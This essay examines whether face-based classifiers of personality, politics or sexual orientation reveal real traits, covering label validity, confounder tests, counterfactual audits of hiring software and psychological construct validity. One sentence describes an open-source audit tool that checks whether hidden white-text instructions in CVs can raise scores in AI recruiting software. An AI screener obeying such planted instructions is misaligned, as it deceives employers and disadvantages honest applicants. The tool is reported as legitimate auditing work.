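A researcher who has a correct explanation of what a classifier's output depends on can still draw the wrong conclusion about people. Sullivan, in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, gives the example of a highly accurate network that medical researchers trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk. A faithful explanation would show that asthma lowered the score, and patients with asthma really did die less often, but this was because of the treatment hospitals were already giving them. A doctor who sent them home because of their low scores would have taken away the treatment that kept their risk low.

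### From a score to a trait

To conclude that a trait is linked to facial appearance, a researcher needs four premises. A faithful explanation bears on only two of them.

| Premise | What a faithful explanation can add | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The score predicts the label in new people | Nothing directly | Tests on people from other sources |
| The score depends on the face | A direct answer | Nothing, if the explanation really is faithful |
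| What the classifier uses in the face is not presentation, camera or demographics | It can expose a cue of this kind, but can rarely rule them all out | Controlled photographs, face scans, records of age, gender and ethnicity |
| The label captures the trait | Nothing | Evidence about where the labels came from and what else affects them |

A heat map can refute the premise that a classifier's predictions don't depend on presentation, camera or demographics, as the heat on the Danish candidates' collars did. It can rarely confirm that premise, because heat on the jaw could come from either a large jaw or a tilted head.

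In their laboratory study of political orientation, Kosinski and colleagues accounted for demographics using participants' records, not the heat map. Age, gender and perceived ethnicity predicted political orientation with a correlation of 0.23. Adding the face-based predictions raised the correlation to 0.31, so the faces carried some information that those three characteristics did not. Ethnicity was coded only as white or non-white, but the result was nearly the same among white participants alone (0.30).

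The premise about the label is easy to overlook, because a label that mostly captures the trait seems good enough. For weak predictions it isn't. Let *r* be the correlation between the score and the label, and *q* the correlation between the label and the trait. The correlation between the score and the trait can then lie anywhere between

*rq* − √((1 − *r*²)(1 − *q*²)) and *rq* + √((1 − *r*²)(1 − *q*²)).

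The lower limit is above zero only if *r*² + *q*² is greater than 1. For the laboratory classifier, with *r* = 0.22, the questionnaire would have to correlate with people's true political orientation at more than 0.975 to guarantee a positive correlation between the classifier's score and that orientation. If *q* were 0.9, which would be very good for a questionnaire, the correlation between score and trait could be anything from −0.23 to 0.62.

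The lower end is a worst case. If the other influences on the label are unrelated to the photographs, the correlation with the trait is *r*/*q*, or 0.24, slightly higher than the correlation with the label. But sometimes they probably are related. People who like to present themselves well may give flattering answers about their conscientiousness and upload flattering portraits. A network could then predict the questionnaire score from how flattering the portrait is. An explanation of that network could be right about every pixel without revealing this, because the method takes the label as given.

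### Three equally opaque networks

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Emily Sullivan calls this kind of gap link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is meant to inform us about. Sullivan introduces the idea with a model by Thomas Schelling that is simple enough to run by hand. Schelling placed two types of coin on a checkerboard to represent people of two races. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other type, it moves to the nearest empty square. The process repeats until no coin moves, and the board ends up segregated, even though a coin can be in a local minority without having to move.

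Anyone can see how the model works, and it shows how segregation could arise from individual preferences without institutional racism. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation. The model does not show why any real city is segregated. That requires evidence that people actually move for this reason, which studying the coins more closely could not provide. Researchers found limited evidence of this only many years later.

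Sullivan argues that the same is true of deep networks, and compares three that she considers equally opaque. One sorts pictures of moles into melanomas and healthy moles. Doctors know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the link is strong. The network can help a doctor explain why a mole needs a biopsy, at least for white patients, since it was trained mainly on white skin.

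The second network, Deep Patient, learned from the medical records of about 700,000 people and predicted 78 conditions, including schizophrenia. It was unexpectedly poor at predicting uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little. Sullivan takes this to suggest that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, not just the development of disease. The patterns it finds are therefore hypotheses to test in clinical trials and long-term studies.

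The third is Kosinski and Wang's sexual orientation classifier, for which Sullivan considers the link uncertainty "vast". The network tracks grooming and the conventions of dating profiles, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones. The study also treats sexual orientation as binary and fixed, and people who are open about it online as representative of all gay people. The classifier cannot show where sexual orientation comes from. Sullivan allows that it may show that openly stated orientation can be predicted from pictures, though she notes that critics dispute even this.

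The three networks are equally opaque, but people can learn more from some than from others, so Sullivan concludes that link uncertainty, not opacity, limits how much they can learn. Sullivan's lecture slides, *Link Uncertainty and ML*, list ways to reduce this uncertainty: checking that results hold up across different data, doing traditional empirical research, and improving the labels.

### Can the network stay a black box?

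The comparison is good evidence that the link matters, but it doesn't test whether opacity matters, because all three networks are equally opaque. To test that, Sullivan would need networks that differ in opacity but have equally strong links.

A more basic objection is that understanding the network and linking it to the world are partly the same job. A network can predict well by using features that don't help explain the phenomenon, as the X-ray classifier did when it recognised hospitals. To rule this out, researchers have to learn which features the network uses and how it combines them, which is part of understanding the network.

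Sullivan's own discussion of sexual orientation supports this objection. One of her main reasons for calling the link weak is that the classifier responds to grooming. Nobody could have known that from the classifier's accuracy alone, but Kosinski and Wang found signs of it in their composite faces.

Sullivan thinks researchers need to know roughly how the network works, and that saliency maps (another name for heat maps) and similar tests provide enough of this knowledge. This now looks too optimistic, since heat maps failed to reveal a blurred background even when researchers had planted it. In later work, Sullivan emphasises the high-level features a model relies on over its inner details, which leaves little disagreement. A researcher who wants to draw conclusions about jaws has to know whether the network used jaws, but doesn't need to know every weight.

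In *Digging deeper with deep learning*, Beisbart says that to understand why something is the case, a person needs a correct explanation, good reason to accept it, and the ability to reason with it, for instance by working out what would happen if the circumstances were slightly different. A network on its own can provide this understanding only if it contains such an explanation, and scientists typically don't know whether it does. By this standard, the politics classifier provides no understanding of why anyone is conservative, because it can estimate what score a person would get with a smaller jaw but not whether that person would have voted differently.

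Beisbart accepts that scientists can still use a network to gather information for a more thorough investigation. An explanation may not have to be fully accurate for that purpose. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) suggests that understanding a phenomenon may require less strict accuracy than explaining a model's behaviour. The Danish heat map was useful in this way because it gave the researchers something to test by cropping the portraits again.

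Others think Sullivan has misidentified the missing evidence. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that machine-learning models, unlike toy models, are empirically grounded, but that nobody knows which causal mechanism produces the dependencies a network has found. Jensen calls this "mechanism uncertainty" and compares such networks to phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without explaining it.

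That description fits the laboratory study of politics well, since faces photographed under controlled conditions predicted questionnaire answers and nobody knows why. It fits the dating photographs less well, because researchers know neither the mechanism nor how much of the regularity concerns faces.

### What accuracy is evidence for

Andrews and colleagues accept that accurate classifiers have found patterns, but object that the researchers they reviewed presented a cause without ruling out the alternatives. They point out that the Greek physician Galen made the same complaint in antiquity, objecting that physiognomists would call a man with a hairy chest irascible without ever giving the cause.

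They write that a correlation between photographs and criminal convictions cannot support a biological explanation, and that only mechanistic biological evidence could. They likewise require controlled biological experiments for the hormone theory of sexual orientation.

Taken literally, this is too strong. A result supports hypothesis A over hypothesis B whenever it is more likely under A than under B:

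odds of A against B after the result = odds before × P(result if A) / P(result if B)

Nothing in this rule requires the result to reveal a mechanism. Andrews and colleagues rely on non-mechanistic evidence themselves when they cite a study of gay men's brothers. Of the identical twins, 52% were also gay, compared with 22% of fraternal twins and 11% of genetically unrelated brothers. These figures don't identify a mechanism, but Andrews and colleagues reasonably use them to argue that hormones in the womb cannot be the only cause. (Hormones could still be one cause among several.)

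The same rule shows why they are right about the dating photographs. A classifier should beat chance if hormones shaped both faces and sexual orientation, but also if gay and heterosexual people merely groomed and photographed themselves differently. The ratio is therefore close to 1, and the classifier's success gives little reason to prefer either hypothesis.

Given the laboratory study's precautions, its correlation of 0.22 would be surprising if political orientation showed only in self-presentation. The result therefore favours some link with facial structure, posture or another feature the precautions didn't remove. It doesn't favour genes, upbringing or diet as the source of that link, because it would be about equally likely under each.

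Social scientists often report links of this kind without knowing the mechanism, and it would be odd to hold research on faces to a higher standard. The size of the correlation is also normal. Kosinski and colleagues compare it with an average of 0.19 in social and personality psychology, 0.20 for job interviews as predictors of job success, and 0.23 for the effect of alcohol on aggression. The alcohol comparison applies only to size, because researchers can test what alcohol causes by giving it to some people and not others, but they can't do the same with the shape of people's jaws.

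A stricter standard makes more sense when someone will act on the score. Andrews and colleagues argue that acting on a model's output amounts to accepting a causal story. A bank that refuses loans to Black applicants because of a model's predictions treats those predictions as facts about the applicants, when they may reflect the bank's own past refusals. Sullivan argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that when mistakes would be more harmful, researchers need stronger outside evidence for a model and more transparency about how it works.

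Andrews and colleagues also maintain that no inference from data is free of theory. But Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, argue that building a machine-learning model depends little on the theories of the field where scientists use it. Both views fit the research on faces. Kosinski's models of sexual orientation and politics worked in much the same way, and neither needed a theory of what it was predicting. Theory came in when researchers chose the labels and interpreted the results. Even a perfect explanation of such a model would therefore explain only how it turns pixels into a score, and the researcher would still have to supply the account of hormones or genes.

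### Three causal pathways

Kosinski and colleagues do offer causal stories. They group them into three pathways between faces and political orientation:

- **The face affects the mind.** People may treat someone with a large jaw as dominant, and the person may become more dominant as a result, a trait associated with conservatism. Judgments based on faces also influence income, and people who become wealthier tend to become more conservative.
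- **Something else affects both.** Genes account for more than half of the variation in both facial features and political orientation, according to twin studies. Exposure to alcohol or nicotine before birth affects both the face and cognitive ability, which is related to politics.
- **The mind affects the face.** Liberals tend to smile more intensely, which leaves wrinkles. Conservatives tend to be more self-disciplined, and their diet and lower use of alcohol and tobacco may affect their skin and facial fat.

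They acknowledge that some of these mechanisms may be wrong or negligible, but they argue that with so many, it would be "extraordinary" if faces and politics were not linked at all.

That argument is persuasive evidence that the correlation isn't exactly zero, but it gives little reason to think the correlation is large enough to matter, because effects shrink along a causal chain. If each step affects only the next, the correlation between the two ends is the product of the correlations at each step. A chain of three steps, each with a correlation of 0.3, gives 0.3³ = 0.027. About eight separate chains of that strength, all working in the same direction, would be needed to produce the observed 0.22. Some of the proposed chains might also cancel each other out.

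The argument from genes has a similar weakness, because the genes that affect faces may not be the ones that affect politics. If genes account for half the variation in each, they produce a correlation of

√(0.5 × 0.5) × *g* = 0.5*g*,

where *g* is the correlation between the two sets of genetic influences. To reach 0.22, *g* would have to be 0.44. If the two sets were unrelated, the contribution would be zero, however heritable each trait was. The twin studies that Kosinski and colleagues cite for the two heritabilities don't settle how large *g* is.

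The participants' ages also make several of the pathways less plausible. Half of the participants were between 19 and 22, so they had had little time to develop wrinkles from smiling or to grow rich because of their looks. These slower pathways can therefore hardly explain the correlation in the study. Kosinski and colleagues reasonably conclude that the correlation might be higher among older people.

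Kosinski and colleagues note that facial differences between left-wing and right-wing politicians may reflect what voters like in a candidate's face. If conservative voters preferred large jaws, conservative politicians would have larger jaws even if jaws and opinions were unrelated in the general population. The classifier's success with politicians' portraits is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary people than it seems.

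The same heat map would also mean something different under each pathway. Suppose the map correctly shows that the classifier uses lower-face size, and scans confirm that the difference is anatomical. Under the first pathway, the finding would mostly reflect how others treat people with large jaws. Under the second, it might reflect genes or conditions before birth, and under the third, habits. The pathways are useful hypotheses, and researchers could test some of them, for example by following people over time to see whether the face or the political views change first.

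### Faces that belong to nobody

In *Physiognomy Revisited* (October 2026), Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh show how well a classifier can perform without any trait to predict. They asked image models from Google and OpenAI to edit each of 1,002 AI-generated faces to look gay or straight, combined with one of four ethnic identities. They told the models not to add flags, symbols or extra people.

The researchers then trained classifiers to tell the "gay" edits from the "straight" ones. Accuracy was 83–84% for Google's images and 87–88% for OpenAI's. Control classifiers trained to separate two random halves of the "gay" images, or of the "straight" ones, reached 50–53%. The faces were not those of real people, so there was no sexual orientation to detect. The image models had followed the two instructions in consistently different ways.

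Much of the argument from score to trait still holds. The classifiers predicted the label for new images. When Datta and colleagues cropped the images to the face, accuracy was still 85%, so the background could not explain the result. They also checked expressions in a small set of OpenAI's images, where the "gay" edits had wider and more open mouths. Among the 60% of images with the most typical mouth opening, accuracy was 72%, still well above chance. But they did not match the images on mouth width, which differed between the edits even more clearly than opening did, so some of the remaining signal could have come from smiles.

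Datta and colleagues also used integrated gradients to see which parts of the face mattered. For female-looking faces, about 49% of the total importance fell on hair and 36% on skin. For male-looking faces, about 25% fell on hair and 55% on skin. Skin and hair cover most of a portrait, so they tend to get larger shares than small areas such as the eyes. The researchers connect the result for women to the stereotype that lesbians have short hair. This connection is plausible, but the figures don't show that the model relied on hair length.

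If the explanation is entirely correct, it describes how two image models draw "gay" and "straight" faces. Other evidence suggests that they draw stereotypes. When Datta and colleagues had the models write character sketches of the edited faces, without telling them about the edits, jobs in fashion and theatre came up more often for the "gay" versions, and contact sports for the "straight" ones. The same method also worked for criminality. When the models edited faces to look as if the people did or did not have a criminal record, classifiers were right 71–87% of the time, even after the researchers had told the models not to produce mugshots. Classifiers did much worse on faces edited by Qwen, an open-weight model, with accuracies of 54% and 61%, which suggests that the cues depend on the model.

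A defender of research on real faces can fairly object that the premise about the label fails by design here, because the label is an instruction to an image model, whereas a dating profile records something about a real person. The study therefore doesn't show that Kosinski and Wang's classifier detected stereotypes. It also doesn't show that the edited features are unrelated to sexual orientation in real people, since image models learn from pictures of real people, some of whom follow the same fashions.

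The experiment shows that high accuracy, tight crops and a map of the face can occur together even when there is no trait behind them. Only information about where the labels came from can distinguish this case from one where the trait is real. Some published classifiers use labels similar to those in this experiment. The Myers-Briggs classifier was trained on strangers' votes about people's personalities, so a correct explanation of it may describe what voters think an introvert looks like.

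### People who do not fit the profile

Labels from real tests can cause a related problem. Greene and colleagues (2022) found that models linking brain data to test scores failed for people who did not fit the usual profile. This can happen even when a model predicts well overall. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people score high on a memory test and the rest score low. Of the high scorers, 400 have a university degree, compared with 100 of the low scorers. A model that detects only the effects of education on the brain will be right about 800 people.

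However, the model is right about every graduate with a high score and every non-graduate with a low score, and wrong about the other 200 people. An explanation could correctly identify the brain connections the model uses, and those connections could really differ on average between high and low scorers. But the model would still predict a low score for every non-graduate with an excellent memory, and the explanation of that prediction would be as faithful as any other.

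## Which tests can rule out spurious cues?

Researchers can also test a classifier without looking inside it, by changing the photographs, the people or the recording conditions and measuring how accurate the predictions remain. Each test removes one kind of cue. If the classifier still works, that kind of cue wasn't solely responsible for its accuracy, but any other kind might have been.

### The face alone and the background alone

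The simplest way to test whether backgrounds contain usable information is to train a classifier on backgrounds alone. Ras, Dotsch and colleagues (2019) did this for personality in *Background Hardly Matters*, using 10,000 clips from 3,060 YouTube videos of people talking to the camera. Online workers had rated each speaker on the Big Five, so the labels reflect how the speakers came across to others, not the speakers' own questionnaire answers.

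Earlier studies of the same clips had suggested that backgrounds helped predict traits. Ras and colleagues found two problems with those studies. First, in the standard split, 83% of the test clips came from videos that had also supplied training clips, so a network could recognise a bedroom and reproduce its owner's ratings from the training data. Second, none of the studies had tested backgrounds without a face in the picture.

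Ras and colleagues therefore kept all clips from one video in the same group. They trained each of three networks separately on the face alone, on the background with the face painted over, on the two combined, and on the whole frame. In every network, the face predicted the ratings significantly better than the background. The paper's test statistics imply that the gaps in correlation were at most about 0.24, 0.18 and 0.13. Adding the background to the face made the predictions worse, significantly in two of the three networks. But backgrounds alone predicted the ratings better than chance.

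The paper's title is fair as a claim about whether backgrounds improve predictions, but it goes too far as a claim about whether they contain information. The combined network could have given the background no weight, so the drop shows only that it learned weights that suited the training clips better than the new ones. The researchers had also aligned the faces, which gave them an advantage by making patterns easier to learn. They deliberately left the speaker's body in the "background", so the remaining signal could come from either the speaker's clothes or the room.

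A face-only classifier can't use the background, but it can still use any cue that shows in the face. If a background-only classifier did no better than chance, that would be better evidence against cues from photo filters and compression, which affect the whole picture and so would probably leave traces in the background too. But classifiers did better than chance on both the backgrounds in this study and the thin borders of Dawei Wang's dating photographs.

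These tests show what information is available, not what a finished classifier uses. For that, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, added random noise to either the object or the background and compared the damage:

relative foreground sensitivity = (*a*ᵦ − *a*ₒ) / (2 × min(*ā*, 1 − *ā*))

Here *a*ᵦ is the accuracy with a noisy background, *a*ₒ is the accuracy with a noisy object, and *ā* is their average. If a classifier is right 80% of the time with a noisy background and 40% with a noisy object, the result is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Negative values mean that noise in the background lowers accuracy more than noise in the object.

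All the classifiers studied were more than 90% accurate on clean pictures, yet for many pictures of ships and birds, noise in the background disrupted classification more than noise on the object. The noise tests also revealed differences between classifiers that heat maps alone had not. The method would work on portraits, but it would miss a classifier's reliance on a bright wall, because moderate random noise hardly changes a region's average brightness.

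### Baselines and matched samples

In another test, researchers record the obvious confounders, such as age, gender, glasses and head angle, and train a simple model on those alone, without the photographs. If the deep classifier does no better than this baseline, there's no reason to think it has found anything else.

If it does better, as Kosinski's did in the 2021 study of politics, the extra accuracy could come from the trait, from a cue that isn't in the baseline, or from a listed cue that the researchers measured badly. Bad measurement matters more than it may seem. Suppose a classifier's score is nothing but a perfect reading of head tilt, and tilt correlates with the trait at 0.30. The researchers' own software measures tilt less well, so that its readings correlate with true tilt at 0.80 and with the trait at 0.24. After they control for measured tilt, the correlation between score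 and trait is

(0.30 − 0.80 × 0.24) / √((1 − 0.80²)(1 − 0.24²)) ≈ 0.19.

They would conclude that the classifier detects something beyond tilt, and they would be wrong.

Matching controls for the listed cues, such as age and gender. Researchers pair each person who has the trait with someone who lacks it but has the same cues, then test whether the classifier gives the person with the trait the higher score. If the match is exact and a cue is recorded accurately, that cue can't help the classifier tell the two apart. But exact matches quickly become hard to find as cues are added. Ten yes/no cues have 1,024 possible combinations, so a sample of 1,000 people has on average less than one person for each.

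Neither method can rule out a cue that nobody recorded. Suppose a classifier still works on pairs matched for age, gender and head angle. People with the trait may have narrower faces, or they may prefer a phone whose lens makes faces look narrower. The photographs, labels and recorded cues could be identical in both cases, so analysing them could not show which explanation is true. Recording the type of phone would settle this case, but other unrecorded cues could still affect the predictions.

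### Statistical tests for a named confounder

Even for a listed confounder, it isn't obvious how to check whether it has biased the predictions. If conservatives are older on average, a perfect classifier of politics will give older people more conservative scores. The useful comparison is therefore among people with the same politics. Spisak (2021), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling*, turns this idea into the partial confounder test, which has three steps:

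1. Model how the confounder (say, age) is distributed at each value of the label.
2. Shuffle the ages among the people many times, in ways that preserve that relationship, so that conservatives still tend to get the higher ages.
3. Compare how closely the predictions follow the real ages with how closely they follow the shuffled ones. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles that do at least as well.

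The companion full confounder test shuffles the labels instead, to check whether the confounder alone could account for the classifier's success. Neither test requires retraining the classifier.

In simulations with 1,000 people, the partial test detected a confounder that explained about 4% of the variation in the predictions at least 94% of the time. With 100 people, it did so only 17–54% of the time, so failing to detect a confounder in a small study is weak evidence that there is none.

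Spisak also applied the tests to a model that predicted autism from brain scans with an AUC of 0.71. The predictions depended on which centre had made the scan and on how much the person had moved in the scanner. One standard correction reversed the direction of the dependence on movement and strengthened it, from 11% of the variation in the predictions to 36%. A second correction worked for movement. The paper's partial tests still detected a dependence on the imaging centre after each correction (*p* = 0.04 and 0.009), although Spisak describes both as apparently effective for centre. These results suggest that researchers should test again after correcting for a confounder.

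A positive partial test doesn't prove that the classifier uses a spurious cue. If liberals really had smaller lower faces, and lower faces also changed with age, the predictions of a classifier that used only facial structure would still depend on age. The full test can wrongly reject a spurious cue as the complete explanation. In the head-tilt example, it would reject tilt in any large sample because the recorded tilt is inaccurate.

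### Standardised photographs and new sources

Drug trials assign patients to treatments at random, which balances the groups on average even for causes nobody thought of. Researchers can't assign people a personality or a diagnosis, but if they take their own photographs, they can assign each participant at random to a room, camera, photographer and time of day. Any difference between the groups that comes from the procedure is then due to chance, even if nobody thought to list it. In the study of autism and retinal photographs, by contrast, the two groups were photographed in different rooms and years.

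Standardised photography, as in the laboratory study of political orientation, also limits cues such as clothes and make-up, though head tilt is harder to control.

Testing a classifier on data from another source rules out cues that exist only in the training data. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* reports such a test. Eye doctors know of no clear difference between men's and women's retinas in these photographs, but clinicians trained a classifier to predict sex using 84,743 of them from UK Biobank, a large health study. It was 86.5% accurate on other UK Biobank photographs and 78.6% accurate on 252 photographs from an eye hospital.

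Most of the drop seems to come from diseased eyes rather than a different camera, so it is weak evidence that the classifier had relied on some quirk of UK Biobank. On the hospital's healthy eyes, the classifier was right 85.4% of the time, almost as often as before, but it was right only 69.4% of the time on eyes with disease of the fovea, the spot responsible for sharp vision. The researchers took this as a sign that the classifier relies on the fovea, which is plausible, though diseased eyes may differ in other ways too.

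Testing a classifier on data from a new source can rule out a suspected cue only if the cue is absent from that data or no longer correlates with the trait. A second dating site has different software but much the same fashions in beards and selfies, so testing there could rule out cues from the software but not from those fashions. If researchers again took everyone with the trait from one website and everyone else from another, a shortcut based on differences between the websites could still work.

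### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers with access to a finished classifier can change one feature of an input and see whether the score changes. This is the most direct test of a suspected cue, and it works even when the maker of a commercial product reveals nothing about it.

In 2021, journalists at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested software from Retorio, a Munich start-up that assessed job applicants' personalities from video. According to the developers, the software analysed voice, language, gestures and facial expressions. Bayerischer Rundfunk's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023) describes how the team made several hundred clips. In one experiment, an actress answered the same interview questions with the same words and manner in different outfits. In another, video producers edited recordings of a varied group of people, changing one factor each time.

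Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* reports that wearing glasses lowered the actress's conscientiousness score from the software, while wearing a headscarf made her neuroticism score much lower. Adding a bookshelf or a picture behind an Asian man raised his conscientiousness score and considerably lowered his neuroticism score. Darkening a Black woman's video lowered her agreeableness score and raised her neuroticism score. Changes to the sound had little effect.

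The edited clips are the stronger evidence, because the man's face, words and gestures were the same with and without the bookshelf. An actress's performance varies from take to take, so a change in the classifier's prediction between outfits counts as evidence only if it is larger than the change between two takes in the same outfit.

Retorio replied that such factors also count in a normal job interview. Tidy shelves may even be associated with conscientiousness, but using them as a cue is different from reading behaviour, and an applicant can add a virtual bookshelf in seconds. The reply is also hard to reconcile with *Template external applicant*, a model letter to applicants in which Retorio describes the assessment as unbiased and not influenced by skin colour. Software that reacts to a darker video may well react to darker skin too, although the two are not the same.

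Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022), in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, audited Crystal and Humantic AI, two products that score personality from text. They first identified assumptions the vendors had to make for their scores to be useful, such as that a CV's file format doesn't affect the scores. Then they changed one such factor at a time in documents from 94 graduate students and correlated the scores before and after. For decisions about individuals, they required a correlation of at least 0.90. The table gives the range across traits.

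| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the CV | 0.82–0.92 | 0.98–1.00 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of CV | 0.23–0.53 | −0.31–0.30 |
| LinkedIn link added to the CV | not tested | 0.08–0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile 7–10 months later | 0.53–0.87 | 0.23–0.77 |

(The second figure for Humantic AI comes from only 27 students, whose CVs didn't mention LinkedIn. The file-format tests also differed, since Crystal's compared PDF with plain text and Humantic AI's compared PDF with Word.)

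A CV and a LinkedIn profile contain different information, so some disagreement between their scores is reasonable. The participants were also all students in technical fields, and correlations tend to be lower among similar people. Neither fact explains why scores would change with the file format. The low agreement between sources also limits how well the scores can measure a trait. If Crystal's two Dominance scores were equally good measures of the trait, with independent errors, a correlation of 0.23 between them would mean that each correlated with the trait at only √0.23 ≈ 0.48.

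Crystal's median scores hardly changed between file formats, which would have hidden large changes in individual scores. For two people, the Steadiness score was about 30 from plain text and about 60 from a PDF, and for two others it was the other way round. Auditors should therefore look at how far each person's score moves, not just at the average change.

Rhea and colleagues also submitted "CVs" that were blank except for an email address. If Humantic AI had previously received that address with a LinkedIn link, it returned the same personality profile as before. Reporters ran a similar test on two interview products, MyInterview and Curious Thing. According to the AI Incident Database's *Hiring Algorithms Provided Invalid Positive Results for Interview Responses in German*, they answered in German, and the software still rated their English as competent or rated them a good match for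 the job. Tests that use inputs without any relevant evidence are easy to run, and a product that confidently scores such inputs has a serious problem.

More recent tools automate such audits for language models. PyCon DE's *Is my AI Recruiting biased?* presents an open-source program that generates pairs of artificial CVs that differ only in markers such as name, gender or ethnicity, and submits them to recruiting software. The program also tests whether hidden instructions, for instance in white text, can raise a candidate's score.

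The same design would work for chat models that judge people from photographs, but a tester would have to repeat each question because the answers vary. If a model's ratings of the same portrait have a standard deviation of 5 points out of 100, the tester needs about 50 runs with glasses and 50 without to measure the effect of glasses to within two points.

Like the list of confounders, all these tests cover only the cues someone thought to check. They can show that a bookshelf affects the prediction, but if it doesn't, other cues such as curtains still could.

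### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

Explanation methods are useful for choosing which cues to test, even when they are unreliable, because a wrong suggestion wastes only the time spent checking it.

*Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) took this approach to sex differences in the retina. Heat maps from earlier studies had highlighted the optic disc and blood vessels but couldn't show how they differed between men and women. One group had then compared the sexes on about 40 measurements from the same photographs, without correcting for the number of tests. If the sexes differed on none of the measurements and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%.

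Delavari and colleagues divided their photographs into three sets:

1. They trained a classifier on a set of 4,746 photographs and used explanation methods to list every feature that it might be using. They made the list long on purpose.
2. They measured those features in 100 new photographs and kept the ones that differed between men and women, without correcting for the number of tests.
3. They tested the survivors on another 400 photographs, this time with a correction.

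Five differences held up. The area around the optic disc was darker in men. Men's blood vessels had more branches, more branching points and a greater total length, and covered more of one quarter of the retina. The differences were small, between 0.19 and 0.30 standard deviations. Even for the largest, the number of branching points, a random man would have more than a random woman only about 58% of the time. Three of the five differences describe much the same thing, a richer network of vessels. The 400 photographs came from 297 people, so the evidence is slightly weaker than it would be with 400 people.

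The final step is good evidence that men's and women's retinas differ in these ways, but it did not test the classifier, which may rely on something else. To check, the researchers would have to edit the vessels in a photograph and see whether the classifier's score changed.

Heat maps are much better used to suggest hypotheses than as proof. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* found that the maps highlighted the centre of the retina in women's eyes and the optic disc and outer vessels in men's, and sensibly called this a hypothesis. But a review, *AI-driven multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification*, still recommends heat maps to help ensure that a model attends to anatomy and not artefacts.

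Interpreting an explanation may also take more than one kind of expertise. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), Google researchers studied classifiers that predicted characteristics such as sex, race and high blood pressure from photographs of the outer eye and retina and from chest X-rays. They used an image generator to edit the pictures so that each edited version showed one visible attribute that affected the classifier's output. A panel of technical, medical and social experts then discussed what each attribute might mean. The researchers report that the panel found associations that technical or clinical experts alone would probably have missed.

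If a photograph of the outer eye includes eyeliner, an eye doctor might ignore the darker lid margin or look for a disease, while a social scientist would ask who wears eyeliner and at what age. But a panel can also find a plausible explanation for an artifact of the image generator. *TACE* (2024) criticises StylEx, the generator used in this study, because it often changes the shape of the organ itself in medical images. The panel's ideas are therefore also hypotheses, and someone has to test them on other pictures, for example by recording who wears eyeliner and checking whether the classifier works equally well on people without it.

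### A protocol for one imagined classifier

Suppose a company sells a classifier that predicts conscientiousness from a portrait. It trained the classifier on the profile pictures of 10,000 people who had filled in a questionnaire, and reports an AUC of 0.68 for telling the top half from the bottom half. The company says the classifier responds to facial structure. An outside team gets access to the data and the classifier. All the results below are invented.

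1. **Write down the claim.** Before seeing any results, the team agrees that clothes, grooming, expression, lighting and camera would all count as spurious for a claim about facial structure. It also locks away 2,000 people's pictures, which the company hadn't used for training.
2. **Trace the pictures and labels.** Some pictures came from a professional network and the rest from a social one, and the professionals had higher questionnaire scores. Within each website, the AUC is 0.65.
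3. **Build a baseline and match.** Age, gender, glasses, smiling, brightness and head angle alone give an AUC of 0.60. On pairs matched for all six, the classifier gets 0.61, so these cues, as measured, don't explain everything.
4. **Separate face and background.** New classifiers trained on faces alone reach 0.62, and on backgrounds alone 0.56. Something about how or where people took their pictures is still related to the label.
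5. **Take new photographs.** The team photographs 600 new people without make-up or glasses, assigning them to rooms and cameras at random. The AUC falls to 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.50 to 0.60.
6. **Edit one thing at a time.** Back in the profile pictures, adding glasses raises most people's scores and brightening the picture raises nearly everyone's. Changing the wall behind them does nothing.
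7. **Use explanations to look for more.** Heat maps highlight the eyebrows, and counterfactual images make them neater. Raters who don't know anyone's score judge how groomed the eyebrows are, first in a few hundred of the old pictures and then in the 2,000 that the team had locked away. Neat eyebrows go with higher scores in both. Editing them changes the score, so the team adds eyebrows to the list and repeats the matching.

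The early steps need only the existing data and may answer the question before anyone pays for a studio. Here they don't, but most of the original result disappears with the new photographs. The company could still say that its classifier predicts questionnaire scores from profile pictures, partly through glasses, lighting and eyebrows, but not that it predicts them from facial structure. The 0.05 above chance in the studio might come from face shape, luck, or something no one has listed, such as how well people had slept.

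## What standards should predictions of personal traits meet?

Suppose the outside team had found that glasses, lighting and eyebrows made no difference to the company's classifier, and that it was as accurate in the studio as online. The classifier would then predict people's answers to a conscientiousness questionnaire from their faces, but its score might still not measure conscientiousness. Psychologists have worked on this kind of problem since the 1950s.

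### How psychologists validate a test

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) distinguishes four kinds of validation. Predictive validation compares test scores with a later outcome, and concurrent validation compares them with something recorded at about the same time, such as a psychiatrist's diagnosis. Content validation checks that the test covers a fair sample of its subject. Construct validation is for qualities such as anxiety or extraversion, where no other available measure is good enough to establish what the test measures.

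Cronbach and Meehl illustrate the difference with an imaginary test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. For predicting sweat, that correlation is enough. But if the test's author says it measures proneness to anxiety, there are rival interpretations, such as that it measures academic ambition. In their example, the test also correlates at 0.45 with fellow students' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The weak correlations matter as much as the strong ones, because a test of ambition should have correlated with class and career aims. Many of the studies of faces described earlier report only the equivalent of the correlation with palm sweat.

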